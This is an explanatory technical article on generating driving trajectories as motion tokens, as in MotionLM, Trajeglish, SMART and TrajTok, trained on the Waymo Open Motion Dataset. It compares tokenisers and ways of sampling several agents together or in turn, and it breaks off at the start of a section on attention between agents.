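# Generating Driving Trajectories as Tokens

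## The task, the data and the basic ideas

A trajectory is a record of a road user's position and heading over time. Since about 2023, several research groups have generated trajectories much as language models generate text. They cut the movement of cars, cyclists and pedestrians into pieces of half a second or less and match each piece to an entry in a fixed list of typical movements, such as "forward 5 m, turning slightly left". The entry's number is a motion token, and the list is the vocabulary. A neural network learns to predict the next token from the tokens before it, and looking up each predicted token in the list turns it back into movement. The vocabularies are much smaller than those of language models. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) uses 169 tokens, and *Trajeglish* (Philion, Peng and Fidler, 2023) uses 384.

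People build these models mainly to develop and test self-driving cars. Their usefulness for this depends on how closely the generated driving matches human driving on real roads.

### Forecasting, simulating and planning

The same kind of network can do three jobs. In forecasting, it predicts where the road users (agents) around a self-driving car will go. In simulation, it moves every agent in a scene, or every agent except one car whose software is being tested. Philion and colleagues treat that software as a black box that chooses its own moves, to which the model must respond. In planning, the model decides where its own car should go.

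Forecasting, planning and simulation all need a probability for each thing an agent might do next, so one network can do all three, but success means something different in each. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, the paper behind the main benchmark for simulated traffic, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) judge a forecaster by its accuracy and whether it covers the possible outcomes, a planner by safety, comfort and progress, and a simulator by whether its behaviour has the same distribution as real behaviour. A good simulator should therefore include drivers who brake too late about as often as they occur in real traffic, even though a good planner should avoid braking late.

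The jobs also differ in what happens to the model's output. In open loop, the model predicts from recorded states, and its predictions don't affect its later inputs. In closed loop, the model acts, and its next input includes the results of its actions. Researchers mostly test forecasters in open loop, while simulators and planners have to work in closed loop. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, point out that a forecaster effectively becomes a driver when it is queried again at every step. However, it has not been trained to handle the results of its own mistakes. This mismatch between the training states and the states the model's own actions produce is called covariate shift, and it makes a good forecasting score only weak evidence that a model can simulate traffic.

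### Why not replay the recording?

The simplest way to simulate traffic is to replay a recording. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes the nuPlan benchmark for planners, which has a non-reactive option where every other agent repeats its recorded movements. This works as long as the car being tested also does what the recorded car did. Suppose the recorded car pulled away promptly at a green light and the new software waits a second longer. The car behind follows its recorded path and drives into it, and the simulator registers a crash that almost any human driver would have avoided. Montali and colleagues conclude that replayed agents are much more aggressive than real drivers because they cannot deviate from their route.

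The usual alternative is to control vehicles with a rule such as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its desired speed and its time gap to the vehicle in front. nuPlan's IDM cars follow the centre line of their lane, while those in the simulator *Waymax* (2023) follow the recorded path and change only their speed. Montali and colleagues call such agents "overly accommodating and reactive". A planner that cuts in sharply may avoid a collision every time, because the car behind always makes room. nuPlan has no reactive pedestrians or cyclists, on the grounds that their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

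IDM can be too accommodating, but it can also fail to give way at junctions, because it responds only to the vehicle ahead and conflicts there come from the side. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) ran eight-second simulations of difficult nuPlan scenes. The collision rate with the tested car was 2.33% for IDM traffic, 1.53% for replayed human traffic and 1.45% for the paper's own learned agents. IDM's paths were also less varied, and its cars never left the drivable area, whereas the replayed traffic did so at a rate of 4.36%. These figures probably make the learned agents look somewhat better than they are, because the model moved only the agents most involved with the tested car and replayed all the others, which keeps much of the scene close to the recording.

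Researchers have begun to test planners against all three kinds of traffic in the same study. *Driving is a Game* (2025), for example, uses replayed agents, IDM agents and agents controlled by SMART, a next-token model with a vocabulary of 1,024 motion tokens.

### The Waymo motion dataset

Most of these models are trained and compared on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Waymo, the self-driving company, collected it with sensor-equipped cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View, Los Angeles, Detroit and Seattle. According to Waymo's *About* page, the dataset has 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each, or 574 hours in total. Each sample records an agent's position, heading, dimensions and velocity. Every segment includes a map of lane centres and boundaries, road edges, crosswalks, speed bumps and stop signs. The data also include traffic-light states.

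Waymo cuts the segments into overlapping windows of about nine seconds, at ten samples a second. According to Waymo's *Motion* page, each window has 91 samples: ten of history, one for the present and 80 of the future. In the Sim Agents benchmark, a model receives the first 11 samples and must produce the other 80 for up to 128 agents, including the car that made the recording. Waymo holds no formal challenges in 2026, according to its *Challenges* page, but the leaderboards still accept entries.

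Montali and colleagues count 486,995 windows for training, 44,097 for validation and 44,920 for testing. These total roughly 1,450 hours, two and a half times the driving that Waymo recorded, so the windows overlap and the training set is a good deal less varied than half a million separate scenes would be. *MotionLM* reports 1.1 million windows from the same segments, so the number of examples in a paper is a poor guide to how much driving its model was trained on.

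Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, selected the segments by searching a far larger body of recordings for merges, lane changes, turns across oncoming traffic, hard accelerations and close encounters with pedestrians or cyclists. They placed the event near the middle of each segment and deliberately under-represented uneventful driving, which is most driving. Every scene contains a vehicle, 57% contain a pedestrian and only 16% a cyclist, so a model has much less data on cyclists to learn from.

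A logged trajectory is an estimate of the path an agent took. Software drew the boxes around the road users after the recording, using later frames as well as earlier ones. Ettinger and colleagues chose this method because it is more accurate than labelling live in the car. The data also make it harder to compare a model with human drivers, because Waymo states that they mix manual and autonomous driving without labels to tell them apart. The recording car in a given scene may have been driving itself, even if people were driving most of the vehicles around it.

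### Predicting the next token

Take one car and cut its eight-second future into 16 tokens of half a second each, a₁ to a₁₆. Let S stand for everything the model has at the start: the map, the lights and where everyone has been. With 169 tokens to choose from at each step there are about 4 × 10³⁵ possible futures, far too many to give each its own probability directly. The chain rule of probability splits the problem into steps:

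p(a₁, a₂, …, a₁₆ | S) = p(a₁ | S) × p(a₂ | a₁, S) × … × p(a₁₆ | a₁, …, a₁₅, S)

The vertical bar means "given". The equation is exact and requires no assumptions about driving. It reduces the task to a single function that takes the scene and the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To generate a future, the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and computes the probabilities for the next token. A model that uses its own outputs as inputs in this way is called autoregressive, and one complete run is called a rollout. With many agents, the product runs over agents as well as time steps.

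Training uses cross-entropy loss to measure how wrong a prediction was. For example, with a vocabulary of four tokens, the model might give "straight on" a probability of 0.5, "slightly left" 0.3, "slightly right" 0.15 and "brake" 0.05. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded action. If the driver went slightly left, the loss is −ln 0.3, or 1.20, whereas braking would have made it −ln 0.05, or 3.00. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss; if the probability of "slightly left" rises to 0.6, the loss drops to 0.51. Because logarithms turn products into sums, adding up the losses along a trajectory gives the negative logarithm of the whole product above. Lowering the total loss therefore makes the recorded driving more probable under the model.

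During training, the model predicts each token from the logged trajectory up to that point, not from its own earlier predictions. This is called teacher forcing, and language models are trained the same way. Seff and colleagues use it because it tends to make training more stable and requires no sampling. It is also fast because the whole logged sequence is available in advance, so the network can make the predictions for all 16 steps at once. The drawback is that the model is trained only in open loop, so it never learns how to continue after a series of slightly wrong steps of its own.

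### Why classify instead of predicting a position?

The obvious way to predict a continuous position is regression, where a network outputs coordinates and is penalised by their squared distance from the truth. This works badly at a T-junction where half the drivers turn left and half turn right. Suppose that after a few seconds the left-turners are 10 m to one side and the right-turners 10 m to the other. A network that always predicts the left turn is exactly right half the time and 20 m off the other half, so its mean squared error is 200 m². A network that predicts the midpoint is always 10 m off, so its mean squared error is only 100 m². Training therefore favours the midpoint, even though no driver went there and it leads straight into whatever is opposite the junction.

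If half the recorded drivers at a junction turn left and half turn right, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives each turn a probability of 0.5. The average loss is then 0.69, compared with 0.92 if the model gives "left" 0.8 and "right" 0.2. With equal probabilities, about half the sampled rollouts turn left and half turn right. Once a rollout has drawn a left-turn token, its later predictions are conditioned on that token, so it can commit to the turn instead of wavering between the two.

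Nguyen and Fablet (2021) make this argument in *TrAISformer* for ships at a fork between two sea routes. They report that their predictions got worse when they stopped sampling from the probabilities. Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues (2018) show the failure in cars in *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks*. As a vehicle neared an intersection where it might go straight or turn right, a network with one output predicted roughly the mean of the two paths.

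But the junction example is only an argument against regression that predicts a single trajectory. Cui and colleagues solved the problem without tokens. Their network output several trajectories with a probability for each, and training corrected the position of only the one closest to what happened. Another option is to predict a mixture of bell curves. The case for tokens over mixtures is more modest. Philion and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether a mixture is flexible enough to describe an agent's next state, whereas a vocabulary can express every recorded scenario, up to a small rounding error, so the model only has to learn the probabilities. Tokens also have a drawback, since plain cross-entropy penalises a token that is a few centimetres off as much as one that points the wrong way.

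Earlier work on images provides better evidence for categories. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) generated images one pixel at a time and treated each colour value as one of 256 unrelated categories. The model had no built-in information that value 51 lies next to value 52, but it still learned sensible distributions. On a standard set of small photographs, it needed 3.06 bits per colour value with categories and 3.22 with a continuous mixture, where lower is better. *WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016) did the same for sound, after reducing the 65,536 possible levels of an audio sample to 256.

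*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Its Trajectory Transformer divides the reward and each dimension of a system's states and actions into bins, then trains a small GPT-style network on the resulting sequence of tokens. Philion and colleagues describe it as the method closest to their own. The Trajectory Transformer uses a separate token for every dimension, while the traffic models encode a whole step of movement in one token, and this difference affects speed.

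The main alternative to next-token prediction is the diffusion model, which starts from random noise or masked tokens and refines the whole sample over several passes. It learns to do this by repairing deliberately corrupted copies of real examples.

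## Turning a trajectory into tokens

A tokeniser converts trajectories into tokens and back. A rebuilt trajectory never quite matches the original, and the distance between the two is the discretisation error. Researchers build the tokeniser before they train the traffic model, so the token vocabulary limits which trajectories the model can generate. If no sequence of tokens traces a tight right turn, for example, the simulated cars can't make one.

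### A uniform grid

The simplest vocabulary divides distances into equal bins. *MotionLM* takes an agent's position every half second and describes each step by how far the agent moved in x and in y. The axes are aligned with the agent's heading at the start of the prediction and stay fixed when it turns. Each axis covers displacements from −18 m to +18 m, enough for speeds up to 36 m/s (about 80 mph), and is divided into 128 bins, each about 0.28 m wide.

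Using every combination of bins would take 128 × 128 = 16,384 tokens. Most of them would be useless at any given moment, because a car that covered 7 m in the last half second will cover roughly 7 m in the next. So each token in *MotionLM* represents the change in displacement since the previous step. Zero means "move as far as last time", +1 means one bin further and −1 means one bin less. *MotionLM* calls this a "Verlet" step and allows changes of up to six bins either way, which gives 13 choices per axis and 13 × 13 = 169 tokens in total.

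Such a token effectively encodes an acceleration. Changing the displacement by one bin changes the speed by 0.28/0.5 = 0.56 m/s over half a second, which is about 1.1 m/s². The maximum change of six bins is therefore about 6.75 m/s². *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the limit as 3.6 m/s², but that figure does not follow from the bin width. A limit of 6.75 m/s² covers hard braking, though a full emergency stop on a dry road can exceed it. The bins are coarse for pedestrians. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 0.70 m per half-second step, or two and a half bins, so the reconstructed speed has to switch between about 1.1 and 1.7 m/s.

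Another drawback of the fixed axes is that the same action needs different tokens depending on the car's heading. After a 90-degree left turn, for example, braking shows up as a change in y instead of x. The other tokenisers below avoid this by measuring each step from the agent's current position and heading. Wang and colleagues found that this change also made *MotionLM*'s tokens easier to predict.

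### Matching from where the last token ended

Suppose a car has just covered 4.20 m in half a second and now brakes while turning left. The x axis points forward along its original heading, and the y axis points left. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the available displacements be whole multiples of 0.28 m. Over the next four steps, the car actually moves 3.74, 3.18, 2.62 and 2.06 m in x, and 0.38, 0.66, 0.94 and 1.22 m in y.

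The obvious procedure, rounding each displacement to the nearest multiple, can let errors accumulate. The rounded x displacements are 3.64, 3.08, 2.52 and 1.96 m, each 10 cm too short, and each y displacement is also 10 cm too short. After two seconds, the car's reconstructed position is 40 cm behind on both axes, or 57 cm from its true position.

The alternative is to choose, at every step, the token that brings the rebuilt car closest to the true position. After one step the rebuilt car is at (3.64, 0.28), and the real car's next position is (6.92, 1.04). The remaining distance in x is 3.28 m, which is closer to 3.36 than to 3.08, so the program rounds up where the simple procedure rounded down.

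| Time | True position (x, y), m | Each step rounded separately | Matched from the rebuilt position | Token (change in bins, x and y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3.74, 0.38 | 3.64, 0.28 | 3.64, 0.28 | −2, +1 |
| 1.0 s | 6.92, 1.04 | 6.72, 0.84 | 7.00, 1.12 | −1, +2 |
| 1.5 s | 9.54, 1.98 | 9.24, 1.68 | 9.52, 1.96 | −3, 0 |
| 2.0 s | 11.60, 3.20 | 11.20, 2.80 | 11.48, 3.08 | −2, +1 |
| Error at 2 s | | 0.57 m | 0.17 m | |

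This works because each token has to cover the true displacement plus any error left by the previous token, so only the latest rounding error remains, which is at most half a bin (14 cm) per axis. Rounding each step separately lets the errors add up, in the worst case to 16 × 14 cm, or about 2.25 m, per axis by the end of an eight-second trajectory. *MotionLM* and *Trajeglish* both match this way, and *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) calls it rolling matching.

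The guarantee holds only while the vocabulary contains a token that makes the needed correction. If a real car brakes harder than six bins per step allow, the rebuilt car runs ahead of it until the braking eases. A vocabulary of templates that set position and heading together may have no entry that corrects both at once. This happened in the planner *AutoVLA-D* (2026). With 384 templates chosen by the k-disks method described below, the error on new trajectories grew from 7 cm after one second to 13 cm after four, despite rolling matching.

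A drawback of rolling matching is that it makes the accelerations uneven, as the last column of the table shows. The real car slowed at a nearly constant rate of about 2 m/s² in x, but its tokens are −2, −1, −3 and −2, which correspond to decelerations of 2.2, 1.1, 3.4 and 2.2 m/s². The positions stay close to the true ones because the accelerations jump around the true value, so a network trained on these tokens learns from examples of braking that repeatedly eases and then hardens.

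### Templates taken from recordings

A uniform grid gives as many tokens to movements that almost never happen as to ones that happen constantly. Philion and colleagues instead take their vocabulary from the recordings. Trajeglish works at 10 Hz, so each token is a change in position and heading over a tenth of a second. Their algorithm, k-disks, has four steps:

1. Collect a large number of these tenth-of-a-second movements from the data.
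2. Pick one at random and add it to the vocabulary.
3. Delete every movement within a small distance ε of the chosen one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary is full.

For a vocabulary of 384 tokens, ε is set to 3.5 cm. Random picking tends to select common movements, while the deletions keep near-copies of them out of the vocabulary. Different runs produce different vocabularies, so it helps to run the algorithm many times and keep the vocabulary with the lowest error.

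"Distance" here has to combine position and heading, which have different units. Philion and colleagues draw the agent's bounding box in both states and average the distances between matching corners:

d(s, s′) = ¼ (‖c₁ − c₁′‖ + ‖c₂ − c₂′‖ + ‖c₃ − c₃′‖ + ‖c₄ − c₄′‖)

where c₁ to c₄ are the corners of the box in state s and c₁′ to c₄′ those in state s′. A heading error thus counts for more on a longer vehicle. Turning a car 4.8 m long and 2 m wide by one degree about its centre moves each corner 4.5 cm, while the same turn moves the corners of a one-metre square by 1.2 cm. The algorithm uses the one-metre square when it builds the vocabulary, and the agent's real dimensions when it matches a trajectory to tokens.

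SMART applies k-disks to half-second pieces of trajectory. It builds separate vocabularies for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, so that a pedestrian's tokens can be much finer than a car's. The smallest model uses 512 tokens per type, the middle two use 1,024, and the largest uses 2,048.

### Grids, k-means and k-disks compared

Philion and colleagues tested k-disks against two grids and k-means, a standard clustering method that places a set number of centres and repeatedly moves each one to the middle of the data nearest to it. One grid divided x, y and heading evenly. The other divided only x and y, and took the heading from a recorded movement that ended nearby. This table gives the average corner distance between real and rebuilt trajectories, in centimetres:

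| Vocabulary size | k-disks | k-means | Grid of x and y | Grid of x, y and heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 2.66 | 14.49 | 9.35 | 20.50 |
| 256 tokens | 1.46 | 8.17 | 8.71 | 16.84 |
| 384 tokens | 1.18 | 6.13 | 5.93 | 14.09 |
| 512 tokens | 1.02 | 5.65 | 4.74 | 12.59 |

The three-way grid does badly because it has so few values per dimension. With 384 tokens, it has eight values of x between −0.3 m and 3.5 m, spaced 54 cm apart, so over a tenth of a second neighboring values differ by 5.4 m/s. Philion and colleagues gridded the displacement itself, without the Verlet rule that lets *MotionLM* use all its tokens for values close to the previous one, so this result doesn't test *MotionLM*'s grid.

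Most of the fivefold advantage of k-disks over k-means in Philion and colleagues' table probably comes from heading, which their k-means ignored when grouping movements but which the measure of success included. The advantage disappeared in later comparisons. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TrajTok*, found average errors of 2.24 cm for k-means and 2.04 cm for k-disks, with 2,000 half-second tokens for vehicles. *AutoVLA-D* included heading in its k-means and, with 384 tokens, found an error of 8.6 cm after four seconds on new trajectories, against 13.5 cm for k-disks. With 1,536 tokens, the two methods were about equally accurate. K-means remains in use, and *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) builds its vocabulary by applying it to half-second pieces.

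Averages also don't show how the errors are spread. In Philion and colleagues' test, k-means rebuilt more trajectories to within 2 cm than k-disks did, but it rebuilt a group of others badly. K-disks rebuilt nearly every trajectory in the Waymo motion dataset to within 6 cm. The k-disks error pattern seems preferable for simulation, since the trajectories that k-means rebuilds badly are likely to be the unusual ones.

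### A grid filtered by data

K-disks copies its templates from recordings, so it is limited to movements that someone made near a Waymo car, and it also copies recording errors. Zhang and colleagues found k-disks and k-means templates that no vehicle could follow. A plain grid has the opposite problem because it covers everything, including sideways jumps of more than a metre in half a second. Zhang and colleagues' tokeniser, TrajTok, starts from a grid and uses data to select which cells to keep.

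They cut all the recordings into half-second paths and add a mirror image of each, so that every left turn also supplies a right turn. Then they lay a grid over the points where the paths end. For vehicles, the grid extends from 5 m behind the agent to 20 m ahead and 1.5 m to either side, in cells of 10 cm by 5 cm, for a total of 15,000. They mark every cell that contains at least one end point.

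The next step cleans up the map by counting each cell's marked neighbours, up to four cells away in every direction. The program removes marked cells with 20 or fewer marked neighbours, which are probably recording errors, and adds empty cells with at least 20, which probably represent movements that are possible but were not recorded. Each marked cell then becomes one token. Its path is the average of the recorded paths that end there or, if there are none, a smooth curve to the centre of the cell. The vocabulary has 8,040 tokens for vehicles, 2,798 for cyclists and 3,001 for pedestrians.

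To test whether any of this improves the driving, Zhang and colleagues trained the SMART network with five different tokenisers on a fifth of the Waymo training data. They evaluated the simulated traffic with the Sim Agents benchmark's realism score, which is higher when the recorded behaviour is more likely under the simulation.

| Tokeniser | Average error for vehicles, cm | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
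| k-means | 2.24 | 0.7476 |
| Uniform grid | 8.13 | 0.7527 |
| k-disks | 2.04 | 0.7584 |
| Learned codebook (VQ-VAE) | not given | 0.7596 |
| TrajTok | 5.20 | 0.7702 |

TrajTok has the best score but more than twice the error of k-disks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that once the average error is low, other properties matter more. This is plausible, since a few centimetres are small beside a model's errors in predicting what a driver will do. But the table doesn't quite establish it, because the errors are for vocabularies of 2,000 tokens and TrajTok's score may be for a larger one. Elsewhere the paper gives the same score of 0.7702 for grid settings that produce 8,040 vehicle tokens, and those finer cells would have a smaller error. The comparison between k-means and k-disks is stronger evidence, since they have almost the same error and still differ by 0.011 in realism.

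Coverage seems to matter most when the data are limited. When Zhang and colleagues built the vocabularies from nuScenes but trained and tested the models on Waymo's dataset, the realism score fell by 0.0234 with k-disks and 0.0061 with TrajTok. Cutting the recorded paths used to build the vocabulary from ten million to 100,000 lowered the score by 0.0142 with k-disks and 0.0027 with TrajTok. Symmetry had a smaller effect. Mirroring the data raised the score by 0.0026 with k-disks, 0.0050 with k-means and 0.0032 with TrajTok. With only one score for each version, gains this small are hard to distinguish from random variation between training runs.

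### Partial credit for near misses

Plain cross-entropy ignores how far a wrong token is from the recorded one, and so does label smoothing, a common adjustment in machine learning. Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the recorded token from 1 to 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε equally among all the other tokens. SMART uses ε = 0.1. A network that matched these targets exactly would pick one of the other tokens, regardless of distance, in about one step out of ten. An agent whose tokens were sampled directly from those probabilities would have about an 80% chance of making at least one such move over 16 steps. SMART avoids most of these moves by sampling only from the five most likely tokens at each step.

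Zhang and colleagues keep the same ε but divide it according to distance. If token j is the recorded one and cᵢ is the path of token i, the target probability for every other token is

yᵢ = ε kᵢ / Σₘ kₘ, with kᵢ = 1 / ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over all tokens except j. Say there are three other tokens, at 0.1 m, 0.2 m and 2 m from the recorded path. Their weights are 100, 25 and 0.25, so with ε = 0.1 they receive probabilities of about 0.080, 0.020 and 0.0002. Ordinary smoothing would give all three the same share.

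This change to the loss improves the score about as much as the new vocabulary does. Replacing ordinary smoothing with distance-based smoothing raised the k-disks score from 0.7443 to 0.7584, while keeping ordinary smoothing and switching to the TrajTok vocabulary raised it to 0.7597. Making both changes raised it to 0.7702. The training time per pass through the data barely changed, at 18 minutes 34 seconds against 18 minutes 25 seconds.

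### Codebooks learned by a network

A network can also learn the vocabulary, by a method called vector quantisation. An encoder network compresses a piece of trajectory into a short list of numbers, and the program replaces that list with the nearest entry in a table called the codebook. The token is that entry's number in the table. A decoder network turns the entry back into a path. Training adjusts the encoder, the codebook and the decoder together so that the decoded path matches the original, with a penalty that keeps the encoder's outputs close to the codebook entries. The method is popular for images, where nobody could write a useful list of templates by hand, and some planners use it for driving. *NativeDrive* (2026) describes each second of movement with four tokens from a codebook of 2,048 entries.

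A trajectory is much simpler than an image, since each state is just a position and a heading, so a network has less to discover. Wu and colleagues compared a learned codebook with k-disks in SMART. When they trained and tested on Waymo data, the codebook did slightly better on the part of the realism score that covers speed and acceleration (0.461 against 0.453). When they trained on nuPlan data and tested on Waymo's, it did much worse than k-disks on interactions between agents (0.687 against 0.785) and on keeping to the road (0.703 against 0.797). They suspect that the codebook had overfitted to the training set. However, SMART also turns the road layout into tokens, and the learned version replaced both vocabularies, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the movement tokens from that of the map tokens.

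### How many tokens, and how long a step?

A larger vocabulary reduces the discretisation error but leaves fewer examples of each token to learn from. Philion and colleagues plotted how often each token occurs and found that larger vocabularies had a longer tail of rarely used tokens. This is a problem for simulation because people testing self-driving cars want to see swerves and emergency stops, which are rare in the recordings.

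Realism peaks at an intermediate vocabulary size, though the scores change little around it. In *TrajTok*, the technical report that preceded the paper, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) got realism scores of 0.7414 for k-disks with 1,024 tokens per agent type, 0.7446 with 2,048 and 0.7429 with 3,072. TrajTok scored 0.7533 with about 2,000 vehicle tokens, 0.7579 with about 8,000 and 0.7554 with about 12,000. Even the smallest TrajTok vocabulary beat the best k-disks one, so which movements the vocabulary contains matters more than how many. Speed hardly limits vocabulary size, since going from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens lengthened a 16-step rollout only from 399 to 441 milliseconds.

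The length of the time step has a larger effect on the amount of computation. An eight-second future takes 16 tokens per agent at 2 Hz and 80 at 10 Hz. For the 128 agents in the largest benchmark scenes, the totals are 2,048 and 10,240 tokens, respectively. If a network compares every token with every other, five times as many tokens require 25 times as many comparisons. A model at 10 Hz also feeds its output back in five times as often, which gives it more chances to drift from realistic states.

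Shorter steps make it easier to cover the possible motions with a small vocabulary. A road user can't get far in a tenth of a second, and the grids in Trajeglish cover only 3.8 m by 0.4 m. TrajTok's half-second grid for vehicles covers 25 m by 3 m, about 50 times the area, which helps explain why it needs thousands of tokens where Trajeglish uses 384. Half-second tokens can still produce smooth output, because a token can contain a whole path. Each TrajTok token holds five positions a tenth of a second apart, so a model that picks a token twice a second still produces the ten positions a second that the benchmark requires.

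*MotionLM* justifies its half-second steps by pointing to human reaction times. An unimpaired driver generally needs at least 500 milliseconds to lift off the accelerator after the vehicle ahead brakes, so having agents choose their moves simultaneously, without seeing each other's choices, does little harm. This is reasonable, but with a fixed step, the delay depends on when the vehicle ahead brakes. The follower can respond almost at once, faster than any person, if the braking comes just before the next token is due, but carries on for nearly half a second if it comes just after. Simulated agents also all make their decisions at the same moments, unlike real drivers. At 10 Hz the steps are too short for these effects to be noticeable, but the tokens no longer prevent a simulated driver from reacting within a tenth of a second, so the model has to learn human delays from the data.

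*MotionLM* also suggests that coarse tokens may help limit the build-up of small errors by hiding some precision from the network. In support, it notes that its training needed no added noise, whereas SMART and Trajeglish use noise to prepare their models for their own mistakes. None of these papers isolates the effect of step length, and Wu and colleagues list step length and vocabulary size among the choices they did not test.

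### What a poor tokeniser does to the traffic

The cleanest test of a tokeniser is to convert recorded scenes into tokens and back, without a traffic model. Philion and colleagues did this and counted how often the agents' bounding boxes overlapped. In dense traffic, a shift of a few centimetres can turn a near miss into a contact, so a coarse vocabulary creates collisions that were not in the recording. With k-disks, 384 tokens were enough to avoid adding collisions. With either kind of grid, the rebuilt trajectories also jittered, and their error rose and fell as each correction overshot.

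Jitter also carries over into what the model generates. Trajeglish did better than earlier models on interactions between agents but worse on speeds and accelerations, and Philion and colleagues suspected that the tokens were the cause. They trained a small additional network to recover the original heading from a tokenised trajectory, which reduced the average heading error from 0.58 to 0.33 degrees. The score for speeds and accelerations rose only from 0.3963 to 0.4065, so rough headings were part of the problem but probably not the main part.

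Missing tokens can cause a different kind of failure. In one scene from Zhang and colleagues, a simulated car in a right-turn lane turns too little and hits the edge of the road when using a k-disks vocabulary with few turning movements, but stays in the lane when using TrajTok's vocabulary. In another, two cars approaching each other in a car park collide when using a k-means vocabulary but give way when using TrajTok's. These are single scenes chosen to illustrate the point, and each model had learned its own probabilities, so the vocabulary may not be the only cause.

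In *MotionLM*'s Verlet rule, one token means "repeat the last displacement". A model can keep choosing it even when the right token is available, much as a language model can get stuck repeating a word. Wang and colleagues saw this in fewer than 0.5% of cases with their version of the tokeniser. Some of these were simple scenes, in which the car kept its speed and direction until it hit an obstacle or the edge of the road.

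## Predicting the next token for every road user

Unlike a language model, which continues one sequence, a traffic model needs a new token for every agent at every step, and what each agent does depends on the others. Treating all the moves at one step as a single choice is impractical because, with the 169 tokens of *MotionLM* and eight agents, there would be about 7 × 10¹⁷ options. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) rules out scoring every joint move for the same reason. The models therefore compute separate probabilities for each agent. They differ in whether those probabilities depend on the other agents' moves at the same step.

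### Choosing together or in turn

Let b₁ to b_N be the tokens that N agents choose at one step, and let H stand for everything before it: the scene and every agent's earlier tokens. In *MotionLM* and SMART, the agents choose at the same time:

p(b₁, …, b_N | H) = p(b₁ | H) × p(b₂ | H) × … × p(b_N | H)

In Trajeglish, they choose one after another, and each choice depends on those already made:

p(b₁, …, b_N | H) = p(b₁ | H) × p(b₂ | b₁, H) × … × p(b_N | b₁, …, b_N₋₁, H)

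The second formula is the chain rule again, so it is exact. The first is an approximation because it assumes that the agents' moves at each step are independent given the past. The agents still influence each other over a rollout. If a car brakes, its braking token becomes part of H, and the car behind can respond from the next step.

Suppose two cars have stopped on either side of a narrow gap. In the recordings, one car always goes while the other waits, and each goes first half the time. If the model samples both cars' next tokens at once, each car goes with probability 0.5 regardless of the other, so both go in a quarter of rollouts and both wait in another quarter. If it samples the tokens in turn, the second car's probability of going drops to zero once the first has gone. The error from sampling both at once may not last long, though. A car pulling away at 2 m/s² covers only 25 cm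 in half a second, and at the next step the network's input shows both cars moving, so one of them can still stop.

Choosing tokens for one agent at a time is slower because each draw has to wait for the one before. For 128 agents and 80 steps, that takes 10,240 draws. SMART covers the same eight seconds in 16 rounds, handling all the agents in each round in parallel. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel et al., 2025) still chooses the agents' tokens simultaneously when it extends Waymo's model from two agents to eight. *SceneStreamer* (2025) moves closer to a single sequence by generating tokens at each step for the traffic lights, then for the agents' states, then for their motion.

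Rahmani and colleagues object that ordering the agents introduces an arbitrary asymmetry, since the first agent's next move is predicted without the others' next moves, while the last agent's is predicted with all of them. Philion and colleagues shuffle the order during training, so the network can't learn to rely on a particular one. When they generate traffic for the Sim Agents benchmark, the self-driving car always goes first, as the rules require. Trajeglish handles only 24 agents at a time (32 in a later version), so a crowded scene needs several overlapping groups. Within a group, agents that have already moved come first, and the rest follow in order of distance from the group's central agent.

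Turn-taking also affects reaction times, because an agent late in the order can respond to a move made in the same step. This hardly matters at Trajeglish's ten steps a second, but with half-second tokens a following car could respond to half a second of braking before any of it had happened. Simultaneous choice therefore seems better for long steps, at least where one driver is reacting to another.

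### When the order matters

Philion and colleagues suggest several reasons why drivers' moves within the same tenth of a second might be related, even though real drivers don't take turns. The recordings are samples at fixed intervals, so any interaction between two drivers within an interval looks like coordination. Drivers also communicate through eye contact and turn signals, which the data generally leave out. They may also have settled who goes first before the recording began.

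Philion and colleagues measured the effect by varying how many other agents' next tokens Trajeglish was given when it predicted an agent's next token, and how many frames of history it had. The other agents' tokens always helped. They helped most with a single frame of history, but even then they lowered the prediction loss by only a few per cent. With more than about four frames they made little difference, and the Sim Agents benchmark supplies 11. A likely explanation is that one frame gives positions and headings but no speeds. If the next token for the car ahead moves it forward 1 m, the network can infer that the queue is moving, which a second or third frame would have shown anyway.

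Collision results are less favorable to models that choose all agents' tokens simultaneously. Philion and colleagues found that the full Trajeglish model had fewer vehicle collisions than a version that ignored other agents' same-step choices. This held at every history length they tried, up to 0.6 seconds, and the gap was widest with one frame of history. These findings are compatible because most agents at most moments are in no danger of hitting anyone, so an average over all agents can barely change even when the few close encounters go better.

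They also let the model control one agent while all the others replayed their recorded movements. The agent collided much less when it chose its move last in each step. But the replayed agents had been responding to this agent's real movements, so their moves reveal part of its recorded path. The result shows that the network uses information from the same step, but not that this information makes ordinary simulation more realistic.

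All of these tests used 0.1-second steps. *Bridging Local Observation* argues that even over half a second, inertia makes an agent's own move the main cause of any serious error, and the example of the two cars at the gap supports this at low speeds. At 15 m/s, a car covers 7.5 m in half a second, so two drivers who move into the same space have much less room to correct the mistake. Repeating the Trajeglish test with half-second tokens would be useful.

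### Attention between agents

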